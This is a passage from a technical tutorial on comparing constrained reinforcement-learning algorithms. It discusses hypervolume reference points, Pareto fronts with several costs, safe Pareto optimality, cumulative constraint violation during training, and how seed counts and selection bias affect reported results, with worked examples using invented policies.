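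Some wins are also extremely narrow. In the blending problem, FOCOPS had a return of 0.01 and a cost of 180, and SACLag had a return of 524 and a cost of 33,597. FOCOPS won for 51 values of α and SACLag for 50. At α = 0.5, FOCOPS led by only about 0.00001, because its return was 0.01 above the lowest. A user with a cost limit of 25 could not accept either algorithm.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

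Weighted scores compare single points. To compare whole fronts, such as those of two algorithms that have each gone through a sweep, researchers often use hypervolume. For one cost, it is the area of the plot that at least one policy in the set dominates, measured as far as a reference point with a high cost and a low return. If the policies on the front have costs c₁ < … < c_n and returns r₁ < … < r_n, all better than the reference point (c_ref, r_ref), the area is

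HV = Σ (c_{i+1} − c_i)(r_i − r_ref), with c_{n+1} = c_ref.

For the invented policies A to E and a reference point at cost 50 and return 0, this gives

5 × 10 + 10 × 16 + 10 × 24 + 10 × 24.5 + 10 × 26 = 955.

If one front covers everything another covers, its hypervolume is at least as large. Unsupported points also count toward hypervolume, unlike in a weighted score. Point D adds 5 units, because without it the best return at costs between 30 and 40 would be 24 instead of 24.5.

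Suppose a second algorithm produces a single policy, K, with a cost of 40 and a return of 30. Its hypervolume is 10 × 30 = 300, less than a third of the first algorithm's. If we move the reference point to a cost of 500, the hypervolume is 12,655 for A to E and 13,800 for K. K now ranks higher, although it exceeds the cost limit of 25 and three of the first algorithm's policies meet it.

With a reference return of zero and no negative returns, hypervolume has a simple interpretation that explains the reversal. At each cost limit, take the best return that a set can offer, counting zero if no policy is feasible. Hypervolume is the sum of these returns over all limits from zero to the reference cost. Dividing by the reference cost gives the average return for a user whose limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range:

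| Reference cost | Average for A to E | Average for K |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.1 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

With a reference cost of 500, more than nine tenths of these imagined users would accept a cost above 40. K is better for them because its return is 4 units higher than E's. The ranking changes at a reference cost of about 214. If the reference cost stays at 500, A to E overtake K again once the reference return falls below about −33.

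Researchers often set the reference point to the worst values observed, so it depends on which agents are compared. If the benchmark includes G, the agent that ignores cost and reaches 400, the reference cost is at least 400 and K ranks higher.

Infeasible policies add nothing to the hypervolume if the reference cost is set at the limit. With the reference point at cost 25 and return 0, A to E together score 5 × 10 + 10 × 16 + 5 × 24 = 330. All of this comes from A, B and C, and K scores zero.

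The drawback is that the area now also grows with the margin below the limit. Taken alone, B scores 15 × 16 = 240 and C scores 5 × 24 = 120, although C is the better solution at a limit of 25. A policy with a cost of exactly 25 scores zero, however high its return. This affects real comparisons because algorithms that aim for a limit tend to finish just below it. On the easiest level of CRAX's Reacher task, in which a robot arm reaches for targets, FOCOPS had a return of 149.4 at a cost of 24.6, and PPOLag had a return of 100.2 at a cost of 23.9. With the reference point at a cost of 25 and a return of zero, PPOLag has a hypervolume of 110 and FOCOPS has 60, although PPOLag's return is only two thirds as high.

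Hypervolume up to the limit is a reasonable measure if the final limit might be stricter. If the limit is fixed, the highest feasible return is a more direct measure. After a sweep, an experimenter can also report that return at several limits, which requires no reference point.

### Claims of a better front

Papers that introduce an algorithm often claim a better trade-off between return and safety. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) reports returns 10.3 to 50.2 per cent higher than those of the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit. Lim and Yoo compared their algorithm with six others on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using three seeds and one million steps, and plotted one point per algorithm.

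Both ends of this range come from the two Goal tasks. With the simpler Point robot, KFCPO beat TRPOLag by 50.2 per cent, and with the car-like robot it beat an algorithm called CUP by 10.3 per cent. On the two Button tasks, KFCPO stayed within the limit and the six baselines did not. This is a useful result, but it does not show a higher return, because no baseline met the limit and could be used for comparison.

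On the car-like robot's Goal task, KFCPO dominates CUP, with a higher return and a lower cost (16.07 against 22.29). On the Point robot's Goal task, neither KFCPO nor CPO dominates the other, because CPO had the highest return of all the algorithms but a higher cost than KFCPO (28.05 against 21.46). CPO exceeded the cost limit, so KFCPO ranks higher under a feasibility-first rule, but a CPO agent trained with a slightly lower limit might have met the original one and still had the higher return.

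This matters in practice for KFCPO because each update blends the direction that raises return with the direction that lowers cost. The weight on cost increases smoothly with the measured cost and passes one half at a set fraction of the limit, so the algorithm starts to favour safety before the cost reaches the limit. A baseline without such a margin targets the limit itself and can easily end up slightly above it. Testing whether KFCPO has a better front or only a safer position on the same front would require giving the baselines a margin too, for example by training them at several lower limits.

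*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot et al., 2026) reports that its method significantly expands the Pareto frontiers of existing algorithms. The method changes how an algorithm updates its policy. It finds the small change to the policy's parameters that would most reduce an objective combining return and cost. It then calculates the direction of improvement at that worse policy and applies it to the original policy. In a simplified case with one state and a Gaussian policy, the paper shows that this gives rare harmful actions more influence on the update and rare beneficial actions less.

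The SHAPO experiments compare several existing algorithms with and without SHAPO on two Safety Gym tasks and two walking tasks, using five seeds. They omit SauteRL from the walking tasks, where the cost limit is zero and it would have no budget to track. The main plots show return on the vertical axis and the cost incurred during training on the horizontal axis. For the Safety Gym tasks, this is the total cost divided by the number of training steps, the measure Ray and colleagues used in their rankings. For the walking tasks, it is the total number of falls. Each point therefore combines the return with the accumulated cost of all the policies that came before the final one. A front of such points compares ways of training, but a different plot is needed to check whether the final policy in a Safety Gym task meets its limit of 10.

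This choice suits the aim of the work, which is to make exploration safer. It is harder to judge whether the front has moved. The researchers report that SHAPO consistently improved safety, task performance or both, but improving only one of them counts as dominance only if the other did not get worse. They also describe SHAPO's main setting, the size of the harmful change it considers, as a way to control the trade-off between safety and efficiency. Changing that setting could therefore move an algorithm along its old front as well as beyond it.

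The strongest evidence is a small sweep in which Mani and colleagues trained PIDLag, a Lagrangian method with a PID-controlled multiplier, from several starting values of the multiplier. The trade-off was better with SHAPO at every value. The sweep compares two curves instead of two points, but the controller continues to adjust the multiplier, so the starting value probably affects early training more than the final policy. The researchers also froze the baselines' settings and tuned only the two that SHAPO adds. This isolates the effect of the new update, but part of the gain could come from the additional tuning.

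CRAX illustrates how much tuning can matter. PPO-based algorithms have a clipping setting that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. On the Point Push task, lowering this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to 81–82, while their costs stayed within one unit of the limit. The change moved all three from behind FOCOPS, which had a return of about 50, to far ahead of it. An algorithm's place on a front therefore depends partly on its settings, and a claim of a better front is more convincing if the baselines were tuned with similar effort.

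A front closer to the origin is better only if the vertical axis shows something to minimise, such as lost return. On a plot of return against cost, a robot that never moves may have zero return and zero cost, which puts it exactly at the origin.

### What the final policies leave out

The main comparison in CRAX, like any front of finished policies, shows return and cost only at the end of training. An algorithm that broke the limit for most of that time can look the same as one that never did. Tomilin and colleagues therefore also measured the cumulative violation,

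(1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))) ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt,

where C(t) is the policy's average cost per episode after t training steps, d is the limit, and training runs from T₀ to T₁. A value of zero means that the average cost never exceeded the limit, and a value of 1 means that the average excess over the whole of training was as large as the limit itself.

Cumulative violation was calculated for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS on the easiest level of each task. P3O, which had the most wins in the final comparison, had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid has to respect a speed limit, P3O's value was above 1, so its average excess over the cost limit during training was more than 25. Its final cost was 19.3, which met the limit. PPOLag and PPOPID also broke the cost limit during training but met it at the end. FOCOPS did not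 break it, but it barely learned to walk, with a return of 228 compared with more than 2,400 for PPOLag.

Algorithms can reach similar final results after different amounts of violation during training. On Humanoid Velocity, PPOLag and PPOPID had returns of 2,443 and 2,416 and costs of 12.0 and 14.3. But PPOPID had the lower cumulative violation on every task where either of them broke the limit, which fits the purpose of its PID controller.

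Cumulative violation and Safety Gym's cost per step can rank algorithms differently. If one algorithm has a cost of 25 throughout training and another has a cost of zero for the first half and 50 for the second, their cost per step is equal, but the first has a cumulative violation of zero and the second has 0.5. Conversely, an algorithm that stays at a cost of 5 and one that stays at 24 both have a cumulative violation of zero, although the second causes almost five times as many unsafe events if each unit of cost stands for one event.

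How much violations during training matter depends on where training takes place. A simulated humanoid that breaks a speed limit harms nobody, and a user who will deploy only the finished policy can reasonably ignore violations during its training. If a physical robot has to learn by trial and error, every violation puts equipment or people at risk, and the harm from P3O's fast learning may outweigh the benefit of its higher final return.

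## Reading fronts when there are several costs

The designer of a self-driving car may want separate limits on collisions and on drifting out of the lane. The front then has three dimensions, one for return and one for each cost. The simplest way to show it on paper is to plot return against each cost separately, but each plot leaves out the other cost and can make a good policy look bad.

Suppose policy X has a return of 20 and costs of 10 and 30, while policy Y has a return of 22 and costs of 8 and 60. Neither policy dominates the other, because Y has a higher return and a lower first cost but twice the second cost. On a plot of return against the first cost, however, Y lies above and to the left of X and seems to dominate it. If the cost limits are 25 and 40, only X is feasible.

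Checking the second plot would reveal the mistake, because X and Y are both on the front there. That check fails if we add a policy Z, with a return of 21.5 and costs of 40 and 20. Z seems to dominate X on the second plot, just as Y seems to on the first. X is now off the front in both plots, although no policy dominates it when both costs are counted, and it is still the only one of the three that meets both limits.

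Ties aside, a policy on the front of either plot is also on the full front, because any policy that dominated it on all three measures would be at least as good on the two plotted. A policy that is off the front in both plots may still be on the full front.

### A procedure for two or more costs

Suppose that more training adds three policies, T, U and W:

| Policy | Return | First cost | Second cost | Feasible at 25 and 40? | On the full front? |
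|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 10 | 30 | yes | yes |
| Y | 22 | 8 | 60 | no | yes |
| Z | 21.5 | 40 | 20 | no | yes |
| T | 20.5 | 24 | 22 | yes | yes |
| U | 21 | 20 | 39 | yes | yes |
| W | 19 | 12 | 34 | yes | no |

Y is the whole front on the first plot, and Y and Z are the front on the second. A knee calculated from either plot would ignore all four feasible policies. A safer procedure has three steps:

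1. Remove every policy that exceeds any limit. This leaves X, T, U and W.
2. Compare the remaining policies on return and all costs together. X dominates W, so W drops out.
3. Plot return against each cost, and use colour to show the other cost.

On the first plot, T still lies below and to the right of U, but its colour shows a second cost of 22, compared with 39 for U. On the second plot, X lies below and to the right of T, but its first cost is 10, compared with 24 for T.

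The order of the first two steps doesn't affect the result, because only a feasible policy can dominate a feasible one. But removing infeasible policies first keeps their extreme values from stretching the axes and the colour scale.

The infeasible policies are worth keeping for anyone who would accept a mixture of policies, because two policies that each break a limit can together meet both on average. Choosing between Y and Z by coin toss before each episode gives an average return of 21.75 and average costs of 24 and 40. This mixture meets both limits and has a higher return than U, the best feasible policy in the table.

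With three or more costs, a single colour scale is no longer enough. An alternative is for each plot to show one cost and include every policy that keeps the other costs within their limits. If the second cost has to stay within 40, raising the first limit from 25 to 40 would allow Z and increase the best return from 21 to 21.5. If the first cost has to stay within 25, raising the second limit from 40 to 60 would allow Y and increase the best return to 22. These plots show how much return is lost because of each limit. We could instead select only policies whose second cost is close to its limit, say between 35 and 40, so that they are similar on that cost. Such a narrow range would leave only U in this example, so this approach needs many more trained policies.

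Huang and colleagues, who developed LP3, show plots of this kind for simulated walker and humanoid tasks with three and four objectives. Each task has constraints on two of its objectives. Three objectives form three pairs and four form six, so a reader has to combine several plots to judge a single policy. The plots also show only one seed, so they are more useful for illustrating how the policies spread out than for measuring the front.

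### Why more measures make the front less informative

With each extra measure, there is another way a policy can do worse than one it would otherwise dominate. If the measures are independent random numbers without ties, the probability that one given policy dominates another is 1/4 with two measures and 1/16 with four.

We can also calculate how many of n random policies remain undominated on k measures. Rank the policies by the last measure, best first. The policy in place i is undominated if none of those ranked above it beats it on all the other k − 1 measures. The expected number is therefore

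M(n, k) = Σ M(i, k − 1)/i, summed over i from 1 to n, with M(n, 1) = 1.

For 100 policies, this gives:

| Measures | Expected number undominated |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 9 | 89 |

Adding measures tends to put more policies on the Pareto front, so being on the front is less of an achievement. With nine measures, checking for dominance would eliminate only about 11 of 100 random policies. A policy can also stay on the front by having the lowest value of one minor cost, however badly it does on everything else. Trained policies are not random, but the same tendency holds for them. Costs that rise and fall together act almost like a single cost and keep the number of policies on the front down, while a conflict between return and cost pushes it up.

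Covering the front also becomes harder. Spoor and colleagues needed 250 training runs per task to sweep the multiplier for a single cost. With two costs, trying every combination of 25 multipliers per cost with the same number of seeds would take 6,250 runs. C-MORL avoids such a grid, and Liu and colleagues tested it with up to nine objectives.

Percentage gains in hypervolume also become difficult to compare. Liu and colleagues report up to 35 per cent more hypervolume than earlier methods, but only up to 9 per cent more expected utility, which averages the score of the best available policy over different preferences. Such a gap can arise because hypervolume multiplies the objectives together. If every policy improves by 9 per cent on each of four objectives, measured from the reference point, hypervolume rises by 41 per cent.

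### One multiplier for each constraint

With several costs, the Lagrangian has a separate multiplier for each:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σ λ_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i).

Each λ_i is the slope of the best return with respect to the i-th limit, with the other limits fixed. In theory, the multipliers therefore show which constraints are most restrictive without a plot.

Paternain and colleagues tested this idea in their work on primal-dual methods. A simulated agent had to reach a goal on a square map with five obstacles. Its reward increased as it got closer to the goal, and it had to stay clear of each obstacle with 99.9 per cent probability. After 40,000 training iterations, the lowest multiplier was 1.128, for a round obstacle in the middle of the map that was easy to go around. The highest was 2.835, for a rectangular obstacle near the goal that forced a long detour. The multipliers also made it possible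 to rank two obstacles whose difficulty was hard to judge by eye.

The researchers then removed one obstacle at a time and retrained the agent. Removing the obstacle with the highest multiplier improved the reward most, and removing the one with the lowest multiplier improved it least.

This result was not guaranteed, because a multiplier describes a small change in a limit and removing an obstacle is a large one. With several costs, the upper bound on return that follows from a zero duality gap becomes

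J_R(π) ≤ V(d) + Σ λ_i (J_Ci(π) − d_i),

where V(d) is now the best return under all the limits. Let π be the best policy after we remove the first constraint. It still meets the other limits, so their terms are zero or negative, and the gain in return is at most

λ_1 (J_C1(π) − d_1).

The possible gain therefore depends on both the multiplier and how far the new policy exceeds the old limit. For example, a constraint with a multiplier of 1 could be worth up to 10 units of return if the new policy exceeds its limit by 10, while one with a multiplier of 2 could be worth at most 6 if the excess is only 3. The experiment is thus evidence that the multipliers identified the most and least restrictive obstacles on this map.

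Two facts limit what we can conclude from these multipliers. First, all five constraints had the same form and required probability. If one cost counted collisions and another measured motor temperature, their multipliers would have different units, and the larger number would not necessarily belong to the more restrictive limit. Second, the final policy was safer than required, which Paternain and colleagues attribute to their approximate updates. At an exact solution, a limit that the policy satisfies with a margin has a multiplier of zero, so these positive multipliers can only be approximate slopes.

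The same experiment also included runs with one fixed weight for all five obstacles. With a weight of 1.128, the agent did not reach the required level of safety. With a weight of 2.835, it reached that level but earned less reward than with separate multipliers. Giving every obstacle the same weight is equivalent to adding up the five costs and weighting the total.

### Adding costs, separating them or ranking them

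Adding the costs together leaves a single multiplier and a front that fits on one plot. This works well if the harms are interchangeable or the designer can convert them into a common unit, such as repair bills. Safety Gym's default cost merges harms in a similar way by counting unsafe steps of every kind equally.

However, a single total limit cannot replace separate limits. In the table of six policies, adding the limits of 25 and 40 gives a total limit of 65. Z would then be the solution, because its total cost is 60 and it has the highest return of the policies within this limit, but its first cost is 15 over its own limit. A total limit guarantees that both original limits are met only if it is 25 or lower, and none of the six policies has a total cost that low.

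Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used separate limits for problems where adding the costs would make little sense. Their legged robots had separate constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. In another task, two robots moved towards goals, and each had its own limit on collisions. A limit on total collisions would have let one robot use up the whole allowance.

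With separate limits, an algorithm needs a rule for what to do when a policy breaks several of them. The algorithm in *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2025) improves the rewards when all constraints are approximately satisfied. Otherwise, it picks any violated constraint and reduces that cost. This rule is simple, but lowering one cost can raise another. An algorithm that started from Y and reduced only the second cost might end up at Z, which breaks the first limit. Kim and colleagues' algorithm instead looks for the smallest policy change that should, by a linear estimate, bring every cost within its limit.

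Neither approach helps if no policy can meet every limit. Qiu, Wang and colleagues, in *LPPG-RL*, argue for ranking the objectives in such cases. When a car changes lanes, for example, avoiding a collision comes before staying in lane, which comes before maintaining speed. Starting with all policies, Π_0, they define the sets that remain after each priority by

Π_{i+1} = {π in Π_i : max J_i(π′) − J_i(π) ≤ ε_i},

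where the maximum is over all π′ in Π_i. This keeps the policies whose value on the current objective is within a slack ε_i of the best available, and then moves on to the next objective. A cost enters as a negative reward.

With no slack, the choice usually depends only on the top priority. If that is the second cost, the choice is Z, and if it is the first cost, the choice is Y. Neither meets both limits. Suppose instead that the top priority is the second cost with a slack of 20, followed by the first cost with a slack of 15 and then return. The lowest second cost is 20, so policies with a second cost of up to 40 remain, which eliminates Y. The lowest first cost among these is 10, so policies with a first cost of up to 25 remain, which eliminates Z. U has the highest return of those left, so it is the choice, as it was with fixed limits.

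Unlike a fixed limit, a cut-off set by slack depends on the best policy found. If another run produces an almost idle policy with a return of 2 and costs of 30 and 5, the cut-off for the second cost falls from 40 to 25. This excludes U, so T becomes the choice. A fixed limit would have excluded the idle policy and left U in first place.

The experiments by Qiu and colleagues show how much the rule for combining measures matters. An agent had to stay on a map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The researchers compared their method, LPPG-PPO, with two earlier priority-based methods and with a simpler version of their own. These are the average scores over ten seeds, with higher scores better:

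| Method | Staying on the map | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-PPO, simpler version | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-PPO | 98 | 0 | 427 |

No method dominates another, so all four are on the front. Adding the three scores would put LPPG-PPO last, with 525 against at least 792 for the others, but it is the only method that Qiu and colleagues count as having avoided the obstacle.

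Strict priority would not select LPPG-PPO either, because its score of 98 for staying on the map is below the others' 100. Qiu and colleagues treat both scores as completing the task. The result therefore depends on a pass mark for each task, which works much like a cost limit. The comparison includes no ordinary constrained algorithm, so it does not show whether limits alone would have produced an equally good policy.

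### Dominance among safe policies only

If every cost has a firm limit, we can take the costs out of the comparison once we have checked them. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define a safe Pareto optimal policy in this way. Let Π_safe be the set of policies that meet every limit. A policy π in this set is safe Pareto optimal if no other policy π′ in the set satisfies

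J_Ri(π′) ≥ J_Ri(π) for every reward i, with a strict inequality for at least one.

The idea is older than this paper. Kim and colleagues use "constrained dominance", which they trace to a 1999 book by Kaisa Miettinen, and Gu and colleagues define a "safe Pareto frontier". Kim and colleagues' definition omits the strict inequality, so two policies with equal rewards would dominate each other. Gu and colleagues' definition has the inequality reversed for rewards that the agent should maximise. The 2026 version avoids both problems.

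With only one reward, a safe Pareto optimal policy is simply a feasible policy with the highest return, and so a solution to the constrained problem. For the six policies in the example, the choice of definition and the order of the steps make a large difference:

| Rule | Policies left |
|---|---|
| Dominance on return and both costs | X, Y, Z, T, U |
| Dominance on return and both costs, then remove infeasible policies | X, T, U |
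| Dominance on return only, then remove infeasible policies | none |
| Remove infeasible policies, then dominance on return only | U |

The last rule gives the safe Pareto optimal policies. The third rule leaves no policies because Y, which has the highest return, eliminates every other policy before its own second cost rules it out. Li and colleagues warn about this mistake. Deleting unsafe policies from an ordinary front of rewards can miss safe Pareto optimal policies, because an unsafe policy can have better rewards than a safe one.

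They also object to treating costs as extra objectives with weights, because whether the resulting policy is safe depends on the weights. A further problem in the example is that no positive weights would give U the highest score. Using X in 30 per cent of episodes, Y in 40 per cent and Z in 30 per cent gives a return of 21.25 and costs of 18.2 and 39. This mixture dominates U, so at least one of X, Y and Z scores higher than U for any positive weights. Training can also adjust the weights until the costs meet their limits, as LP3 does, but in this example it would still have to switch between policies.

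With two or more rewards, the safe Pareto optimal policies form a front of their own. Li and colleagues search this front by measuring how far each reward falls short of the best value any safe policy can achieve, then minimising a smooth approximation of the largest weighted shortfall. For finite problems in which the agent may use any randomised policy, they prove that varying the positive weights yields every safe Pareto optimal policy and no others. The best values depend on the safety limits, so changing a limit can change which policy a given set of weights selects.

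A front of rewards alone is also much easier to draw. The legged robots had two rewards, for following speed commands and saving energy, and three costs. Kim and colleagues plotted the two rewards against each other and showed each cost separately, with a dotted line at its limit. A front with all five measures would have needed ten pairwise plots. This matters even more with limits that apply at each step, which Li and colleagues also consider. An episode of 1,000 steps can have 1,000 such limits for a single kind of harm, and a front with an axis for each would be unreadable.

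Readers still have to check the cost graphs, because Kim and colleagues calculate hypervolume from rewards alone, and an algorithm could increase it by breaking a limit. In the Safety Gymnasium experiments, two competing algorithms, LP3 and PD-MORL, violated constraints in at least one task, so their hypervolume there is not directly comparable with that of an algorithm that met every limit.

Removing costs from the comparison also removes information about safety margins. U's second cost is 39, under the limit of 40. If the designer later tightens that limit to 35, U becomes infeasible and T is the new solution. An experimenter who kept the feasible part of the full front would already have T, but would have to train again if they had kept only the safe Pareto optimal policy.

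## What a handful of training runs can show

Policies A to E have exact returns and costs only because they are invented. In a real experiment both are estimates, and an empirical front can be wrong because the experimenter measured each policy over too few episodes, trained too few policies at each setting, or tried too few settings along the front. Fixing one of these problems does little for the other two.

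### Episodes, runs and settings

The number of episodes matters most when harm is rare. The policy in the earlier example averages a cost of 20 because one episode in ten has a cost of 200 and the rest have none. Someone who tests it for ten episodes has a 35 per cent chance of seeing no cost. Over 40 episodes that chance falls to 1.5 per cent, but the measured average still has a standard error of 9.5, so it typically misses the true value by about that much.

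Further episodes give a better estimate for this one policy. They reveal nothing about the policy that the same algorithm would produce from another random seed. Let σ_run be the standard deviation of the true costs of policies from different seeds, and σ_ep the standard deviation of one policy's cost from episode to episode. If an experimenter trains n policies and tests each for m episodes, the standard error of the overall average is

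√(σ_run²/n + σ_ep²/(nm)).

With σ_run = 8 and σ_ep = 60, the value for the policy above, the standard errors are:

| | 40 episodes per run | 400 episodes per run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| 10 runs | 3.9 | 2.7 |

With three runs and a standard deviation of 8 between runs, the standard error cannot fall below 8/√3, or about 4.6, however many episodes are tested. Ten runs with 40 test episodes each bring it below 4.6 with a third as many episodes as three runs with 400 each. But they require training seven more times, which usually takes far more compute than the tests.

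The third error remains even with perfect measurements. Suppose the true front is concave and passes through A, B, C and E. A policy with a cost of 16 and a return of 23 could also lie on it, and its scaled return minus scaled cost would be 0.50, against 0.45 for C. That policy would be a better candidate for the knee than C, but nobody has trained it. By the distance rule, the knee of such a front could be at any cost from about 15 to 24. Training at new settings between B and E would narrow this range, but running more seeds at the original settings would not.

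With a fixed simulation budget, testing more policies leaves fewer simulations for each. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025), which samples strategies and estimates their results by simulation, uses three configurations that each total about 100,000 simulations: 100 strategies with 1,000 simulations each, 1,000 with 100, and 3,333 with 30. If every strategy were equally good, the best measured average would exceed the true value by about 0.08, 0.3 and 0.65 standard deviations of a single simulation, respectively. Sampling more strategies on the same budget covers the front more densely, but luck then has more influence on which strategies appear best.

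### How far apart runs can be

Spoor and colleagues' comparison of three ways to set the multiplier shows how much results vary between real training runs. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each run's figures are averages over about 1,750 episodes, so the spread across the ten seeds mostly reflects differences between runs. On Button with a cost limit of 25, the PID update performed best, with an average cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39. If the costs are roughly normally distributed, 49 per cent of such runs exceed the limit.

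*Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) explains that the standard deviation describes how much runs vary, while a 95 per cent confidence interval describes the uncertainty of their mean. It calculates the interval as the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n. The factor 1.96 suits large samples, but Student's t distribution gives 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three. With the t factor, the interval for the PID update on Button is about 19 to 31, so we cannot tell whether its long-run average meets the limit.

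The gradient update had a slightly higher return on the same task (5.59 against 5.41) and lost only because its cost averaged 26.73. The two average costs differ by 1.9, less than the standard error of that difference (about 2.8), so ten seeds are too few to establish which method has the lower average cost. They do suggest that the gradient update is more consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.30. On Goal, the gradient update's cost averaged 25.52 with a standard deviation of 0.56. The interval for that average is 25.1 to 25.9, so the method very probably exceeds the limit on average, but by an amount that few users would notice.

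Spoor and colleagues point out that a method that meets the cost limit on average can still produce individual runs that exceed it, and they ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit. To keep 95 per cent of PID runs on Button within the limit of 25, the average cost would have to fall to about 11, assuming the spread stayed the same.

Tomilin and colleagues measured how quickly such uncertainty shrinks as seeds are added. They trained their eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task and calculated the 95 per cent interval for different numbers of seeds. Averaged over tasks, algorithms, return and cost, the interval's half-width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With three seeds, the intervals around the training curves overlapped for most of training, and the order of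 the algorithms was unclear.

Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds because adding more made little difference on most tasks. With ten seeds, the intervals were about 5 per cent for Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30 per cent for Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. The hardest tasks still had intervals of around 30 per cent with 20 seeds because the agent sometimes fails to learn anything useful.

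On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs gave similar results by chance. This can happen on any task, since the width of an interval is calculated from the same few runs as its centre. Three draws from a normal distribution have a sample standard deviation of less than half the true value 22 per cent of the time. The larger factor of 4.30 allows for this on average, but a reader who sees three similar results cannot tell whether the method is stable or the results are similar by chance.

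### Fronts that keep the lucky runs

An experimenter with ten seeds at each setting could plot every run separately and keep those that no other run dominates. This pooled front favours lucky runs. If several runs come from the same setting and their scores are normally distributed, the best of 3, 5 or 10 lies on average 0.85, 1.16 or 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The PID update on Button had an average return of 5.41 with a standard deviation of 1.58, so the best of ten such runs would have a return of about 7.8 on average. The pooled front also keeps runs that happened to have unusually low cost.

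The bias grows with the number of runs, so it favors the algorithm that was run more often. If two equally good algorithms are run with ten and five seeds, the best of the ten runs will be 0.38 standard deviations ahead of the best of the five on average, and it will be the best of all 15 two times out of three. Spoor and colleagues' sweeps on Circle had 250 runs for PPO and 75 for SAC. Pooling the runs would have given PPO an unfair advantage, but they averaged over seeds instead.

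Whether the luck is real depends on where it came from. If one training run truly produced a better policy, that policy exists and someone can use it. If the policy merely had an easy set of test episodes, its advantage will disappear in the next test. With normal distributions, the share of a policy's lead over the average that should survive a new test is

σ_run² / (σ_run² + σ_ep²/m).

Suppose that true returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2, and a policy's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10. After 25 test episodes each, the best of ten runs will appear about 4.4 units above the average, but only half of that lead will be real. After 400 episodes each, it will appear 3.2 units above the average, and 94 per cent of that lead will be real.

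Experimenters can correct for selection bias by using one set of episodes to select policies and a fresh set to report their returns and costs. They should report every selected policy, including any that the new results show to be dominated, because keeping only the best would bring back some of the bias. To show what the algorithm usually achieves, they also have to train new policies at the selected settings, since fresh episodes only correct the scores of policies already trained.

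### Averages that match no policy

Averaging over seeds avoids the selection bias, but the average may not match any policy that was actually trained. In the HalfCheetah comparison at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier did best with an average cost of 283.79, but the standard deviation was 427.59. Cost cannot be negative, so the distribution is far from normal, and the usual confidence interval for the mean would run from −22 to 590.

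Spoor and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations for these runs, but one plausible pattern is that the agent learned to respect the speed limit in most runs and ignored it in a few. Seven runs with a cost of 18 and three with a cost of 903 would have almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation. Similarly, seven runs with a return of about 2,864 and three with a return of about 6,947 would produce the published average return of 4,089 and standard deviation of 1,972. The lower return is close to the 2,862 that the fixed multiplier averaged at a limit of 25, where its cost was below 5. Other patterns are possible.

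If so, no run was near the winning point. Its return and cost are the averages a user would get by drawing one of the ten policies at random before each episode. They are also the averages across people who each train once and use the result, although about three in ten of those people would have a policy that exceeds the limit by 500. Plotting the individual runs faintly behind the average would show such a split.

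### How a knee moves

Errors that are small compared with the range of a front can move its knee. Suppose the measured returns of B and C are 18 and 22 instead of 16 and 24. The distance rule then gives B a score of 0.36 and C 0.32, so the knee moves from C to B and its cost falls from 20 to 10. The dent at D also disappears, because D now lies above the straight line from C to E. C still has the highest return within a cost limit of 25.

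If the five policies' average returns have independent errors, each with a standard error of 2 units, and their costs are exact, B will outscore C in about 12 per cent of repetitions. With ten runs per policy, a standard error of 2 units corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.3 units between runs. Halving the standard error to 1 unit would reduce the 12 per cent to about 1 per cent but take four times as many runs.

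C has a fairly clear lead in this example. When G, the agent that ignores cost, stretches the front, C and D differ by only 0.0003 on the same score, and chance alone will decide which ranks higher. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if an experimenter reports a knee without estimating its uncertainty.

### Attainment surfaces

Researchers in evolutionary optimisation faced the same problem earlier, since their algorithms also produce a different front each time they run. Fonseca and Fleming (1996), in *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers*, proposed to define typical performance in a way that resembles a median. The idea rests on the attainment function, which Fonseca and Grunert da Fonseca, in *The attainment-function approach to stochastic multiobjective optimiser assessment and comparison*, describe as the probability that an algorithm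 attains a given goal. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, gives a formula for estimating it from repeated fronts. For return and cost, it becomes

α(d, r) = (number of repetitions with a policy whose cost is at most d and whose return is at least r) / S,

where S is the number of repetitions. An attainment surface is the boundary of all the goals that at least a chosen share of repetitions reached.

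With one cost, we can construct it limit by limit. Take the best return that each repetition achieved within the limit, sort these returns, and read off the one in the required place. The first five rows below show five invented sweeps, the first of which is the front from A to E:

| | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 30 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep 1 | 16 | 24 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Sweep 2 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 26 |
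| Sweep 3 | 13 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Sweep 4 | 15 | 17 | 24 | 27 |
| Sweep 5 | none | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| Reached by at least 1 of 5 | 18 | 24 | 25 | 27 |
| Reached by at least 3 of 5 | 15 | 22 | 24.5 | 26 |
| Reached by at least 4 of 5 | 13 | 21 | 24 | 25 |

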